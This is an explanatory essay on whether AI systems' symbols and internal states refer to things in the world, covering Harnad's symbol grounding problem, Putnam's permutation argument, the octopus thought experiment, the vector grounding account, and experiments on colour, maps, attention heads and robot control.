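In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad, then a psychologist at Princeton University, asked how symbols that a program handles purely by their shape could have a meaning of their own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic program is in the same position.

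Harnad proposed connecting symbols to perception. A system that sees many horses stores internal copies of the images they cast on its sensors, which let it judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from things it might confuse them with, such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Harnad suggested using a neural network for this step.

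Only some words need their own detectors, and the rest can be defined as combinations of those words. If the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience, somebody can define a zebra for it as a horse with stripes, and it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Perception rules out interpretations that logic alone allows. If p17 switches on whenever a horse is in front of the camera, renaming p17 still changes nothing, but p17 can no longer sensibly be read as "prime number greater than 2".

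It is less clear that perception explains meaning. Harnad accepts that a stored image of a horse does not mean a horse, any more than a picture in a camera does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that his remedy links a word to an image, which is another internal representation, and does not explain why the image is about horses.

### Borrowed reference and extra axioms

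Someone who builds knowledge bases could reply that the symbols refer to whatever the people who wrote them meant. Whoever typed "Man(Homer)" meant the poet, so the assertion is about him, just as "milk" on a shopping list refers to milk because the shopper meant milk. This also covers derived statements such as "Mortal(Homer)", because they contain only symbols that somebody had already given a meaning.

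The arithmetical reading can still work even if a builder adds axioms to narrow down what the symbols can mean. Suppose we add that Homer wrote the *Iliad*. Numbers don't write poems, but "wrote" is only another symbol. If it becomes r3, and the *Iliad* becomes d5, the new assertion is "r3(c9, d5)", which is true if r3 means "is less than" and d5 is 10.

Further axioms would rule out that reading as well, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous an argument that some unintended readings always remain. Imagine exchanging Homer with the Eiffel Tower and leaving everything else where it is. Write s(x) for whatever takes the place of x, so s(Homer) is the Eiffel Tower. Now reinterpret every symbol:

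- A name that referred to x now refers to s(x).
- A predicate that applied to x now applies to s(x), and to nothing else.

Suppose we swap Homer and the Eiffel Tower, so that "Homer" refers to the tower and "Man" applies to the tower and to every man except Homer. "Man(Homer)" is still true. If we reinterpret relations in the same way, every other sentence that was true before is still true, including rules about everything. This works for any other swap and any number of axioms. Axioms can restrict the pattern of relations among things, and Cyc's 30 million assertions restrict it far more than two do, but they cannot determine which things stand in that pattern.

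Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticised Cyc in the 1991 article "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He argued that a symbol's meaning depends partly on how a system uses it and on the system's situation, and that a system must take part in the world for its symbols to mean anything to it.

This is a serious problem for the reply about axioms. For example, in the statement "the chemist's shop is open now", the time that "now" refers to depends on when the program uses the word. Adding more sentences about shops and clocks won't supply that time, so the program needs a working clock. Cyc's contexts can record an assumption such as "there is enough light", but a person or a sensor still has to check whether a particular room has enough light.

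Smith's criticism is weaker against the idea of borrowed reference. When a doctor uses Cyc to find patients for a study, it is enough that the doctor and the people who wrote the assertions use the words in the same way. But Lenat wanted Cyc eventually to run its own experiments. If Cyc formed a new concept from the results, there would be no author from whom the symbol could borrow a meaning.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

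A language model starts from symbols that are just as arbitrary. Its developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a number. If they shuffled the numbers before training, the model would learn equally well.

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut"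 with one.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore assume an octopus so capable that the castaways might never notice that it was writing the messages. Even then, its messages seem to have no meaning apart from what the castaways read into them.

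This makes the argument harder to test, because an octopus that never fails no longer gives people a predicted failure to look for, as the original version did. It can support only an intuition about what is missing.

### Reference as a result of training

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that a language model's internal states can refer to things. They call the question the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the symbols Harnad had in mind. They set aside several other things researchers call grounding. Connecting a model to a knowledge base, for example, only raises the same question about its symbols.

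On their account, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing.
- Evolution, learning or training has kept it because it carries that information.

The heart shows what "function" means in the second condition. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have them, so pumping is their function. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

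Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who have dealt with coconuts write about them, so the text carries traces of coconuts. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly suggests that training can turn the traces of people's use of words into stable numerical relations inside a model. People rely on indirect connections too, since most of us can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

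One weakness of the comparison is that a person who learns about uranium from a book already knows words such as "metal" and "heavy" from handling things, while a language model trained only on text has learned no words that way. The model resembles Harnad's learner of a first language. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence on other people's words a substantial difference from the biological case in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper.

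Their main argument for the second condition concerns the training that follows next-word prediction. Suppose judges see two answers to a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and prefer the accurate one. Training then makes "Canberra" more likely and strengthens the internal states that helped to produce it. Those states persist because they helped the model give a true answer, and the answer is true because of a fact about Australia, not a pattern in language. One could object that training rewards whatever the judges believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital, training would strengthen the wrong states. The argument therefore works best on subjects where the judges usually know the answer or can check it.

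More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that next-word training can be enough in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model with limited capacity can often predict text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal values recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's discs or held an opponent's. When they changed the record for a disc from the opponent's to the current player's, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect models trained on ordinary text to track situations this way only in limited areas.

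### Objections to the historical account

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor stage of training should determine whether a model refers, when models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and reference are separate, since a simple animal can have internal states that refer and a complicated machine may have none. Their reply is consistent, but it implies that reference explains little of what makes the models useful.

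If a network's initial weights happened to be identical to those of a fully trained model, it would give the same answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would still refer to nothing, because no training had selected them. If they are right, testing a model and examining its weights cannot settle whether it refers unless we also know how it was produced. Anyone who thinks that identical networks must be alike in meaning has a reason to reject this historical condition.

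In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller, such as a car's cruise control, to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account may well imply that these states refer to something, such as the car's speed. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the account requires so little for reference. A neuron can represent an edge without understanding edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything.

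Philosophers still disagree about whether the account succeeds. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the right question but considers the problem unsolved.

### Colours and maps recovered from text

Experiments can at least show how much of the world's structure a model learns from text. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this with colour. In the data they used, 51 American English speakers had each named 330 colour samples, and they kept the 18 most common colour words. Each sample has a position in a three-dimensional colour space, designed so that colours people see as similar lie close together. They compared this space with the internal vectors for the colour words from three language models that had never received an image.

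One test measured whether words with similar vectors name colours that look similar. For the model BERT, with the words placed in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the agreement reached 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given two pairs of colours, the vectors and the colour space ranked the same pair as more alike roughly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

In another test, the researchers fitted a simple formula that converts word vectors into positions in the colour space, then tested it on held-out colour samples. Its score was the share of the variation in position it explained, minus the share the same procedure explained with the colours shuffled. BERT scored up to 0.76, but plain counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72, so most of this information was already in very simple statistics.

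Text therefore contains much information about how colours relate to one another. Neither test shows that the word "red" refers to the colour red. The similarity test uses only relations between colours, so it would give the same score if the colours were swapped in a way that preserved their similarities, as in the exchange of Homer and the Eiffel Tower. In the other test, the researchers supplied the link between words and colours themselves when they fitted the formula to samples whose colours they already had.

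Similarly, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models represent geographical maps as curved sheets and repeating periods of time as circles. It traces these shapes to simple correlations between words in the training text and finds that the shapes persist even when those correlations are considerably disturbed.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows how such a map can arise without any statement about location. In simple word vectors, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of western places lie closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Closeness to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. A combination of many such words can account for more.

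These findings support the claim that text carries information about the world, even in its spelling. They are weaker evidence that a model uses this information to keep track of where places are, which the condition about selection requires. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal map and check whether its answers about places change to match, as they did with the discs in Othello.

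### How a network connects a word to a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) intervened in this way on networks that learned to connect speech with scenes. They trained the networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two numbers, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech. The network therefore started with no link between the "book" in the scene and the spoken "book", and could learn that they belong together only from the transcripts.

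The researchers tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each. In one context, the scene note describes a child asking for a new book, and the child then begins a sentence with "I love this". The researchers measured the network's surprisal at the word "book", which is the same logarithmic error that next-word training reduces, and compared it with the surprisal when the note mentioned something else, such as a toy. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the object in the scene. LSTMs, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary, hardly did. How often a word's scene-note and spoken forms occurred together explained part of the effect early in training but less of it later, while the effect kept growing.

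Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the input to another. In a network with 12 layers, about seven heads, most of them in the middle layers, carried much of the information from the object in the scene to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching these heads off raised the surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62. If these are natural logarithms, the word's typical probability fell from about 0.85% to 0.36%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the surprisal at 4.76.

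The notes are text, so this network still only linked symbols to other symbols, as Harnad's dictionary does, and Wu and colleagues call the set-up a proxy for grounding. They repeated the experiment with photographs, using a vision network that had trained only on images. Switching off about 13 heads raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

Wu and colleagues conclude that grounding can emerge without special training. They have good evidence of how a network uses its input, and they suggest that these heads could help predict when its output will be unreliable. But they tested the causal link from the network's input to its output. A transcriber or a camera provided the link from the actual book to the input.

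Networks also develop internal symbols that refer to nothing in particular, like the x in a logical rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identifies three attention heads that help a model follow patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. The heads represent an item by its place in the pattern, whatever the item is. Like an inference engine, they would pass the renaming test, so finding symbols inside a network doesn't show whether those symbols refer to anything.

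### What perception and action add

Harnad's remedy suggests that a model with a camera should have a better claim to refer than one without. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, citing CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The task requires only finding the right caption, so they doubt that training selected CLIP's states for tracking anything beyond the match. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that, of 16 networks compared, CLIP came closest to people's fine-grained judgments of colour similarity. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a network can closely reproduce the structure of human colour vision without its states referring to colours.

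They treat robot bodies the same way. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and a separate program moves the robot. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the steps worked, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to.

Current language models can control a robot more directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

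The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

A model that fails to load a dishwasher may still have connected the word "dish" to the object. To act on the word, it has to find the right object in the camera image, and if it mistakes the kettle for the dish, the attempt fails regardless of what people have written about dishes. Text offers no such check. But the connection can also depend on other software. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a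 controller already trained to move it.

It is harder to decide which part of such a system refers to anything. If, after its practice attempts, a model keeps the code that gripped the box and discards the code that dropped it, success in the simulated world has selected what stays in the files but has not changed the weights. In a blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question about AI agents in general, asking whether the content belongs to the model, to one of its tools or to the whole loop. As with an agent that saves a note about a new mayor, the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

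Their account gives a clearer answer for models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on images, instructions and movements together. Training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed, and this gives those states a source of reference that depends much less on what people have written.

### Being wrong about something

Whether a symbol refers to anything is a separate question from whether the statements containing it are true. DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, which was false because the name refers to Kalai, who was born in autumn. If the name referred to nobody, the answer could not have been wrong about anyone's birthday. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model that sometimes hallucinates can have states that refer. Those states must have the function of tracking the world, but they can sometimes fail to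 do so, as a heart can fail to pump blood.

Conversely, the octopus could send an accurate recipe for coconut milk even though, on Bender and Koller's view, its signals mean nothing to it.

Whether a statement is false sometimes depends on what its symbols refer to. For example, NELL put browser cookies in its category of baked goods. The statement was false if the category refers to baked goods, as its designers intended, but if it refers to whatever NELL had learned to put there, the statement was true and only the label was misleading. People who corrected NELL followed the designers' meaning, which is the natural choice for a knowledge base that people use.

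A language model's internal states may have no meaning assigned by a designer. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a blog post that these states may track features of the world that help the model predict text or earn rewards but match no human concept. A state that researchers label "baked goods" might then reliably track something slightly different, and the researchers would record errors wherever the two differ.

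Better grounding would prevent only some mistakes. A camera can show a model that a dish has missed the rack, but it cannot help the model give Kalai's birthday, because his appearance does not reveal the date.
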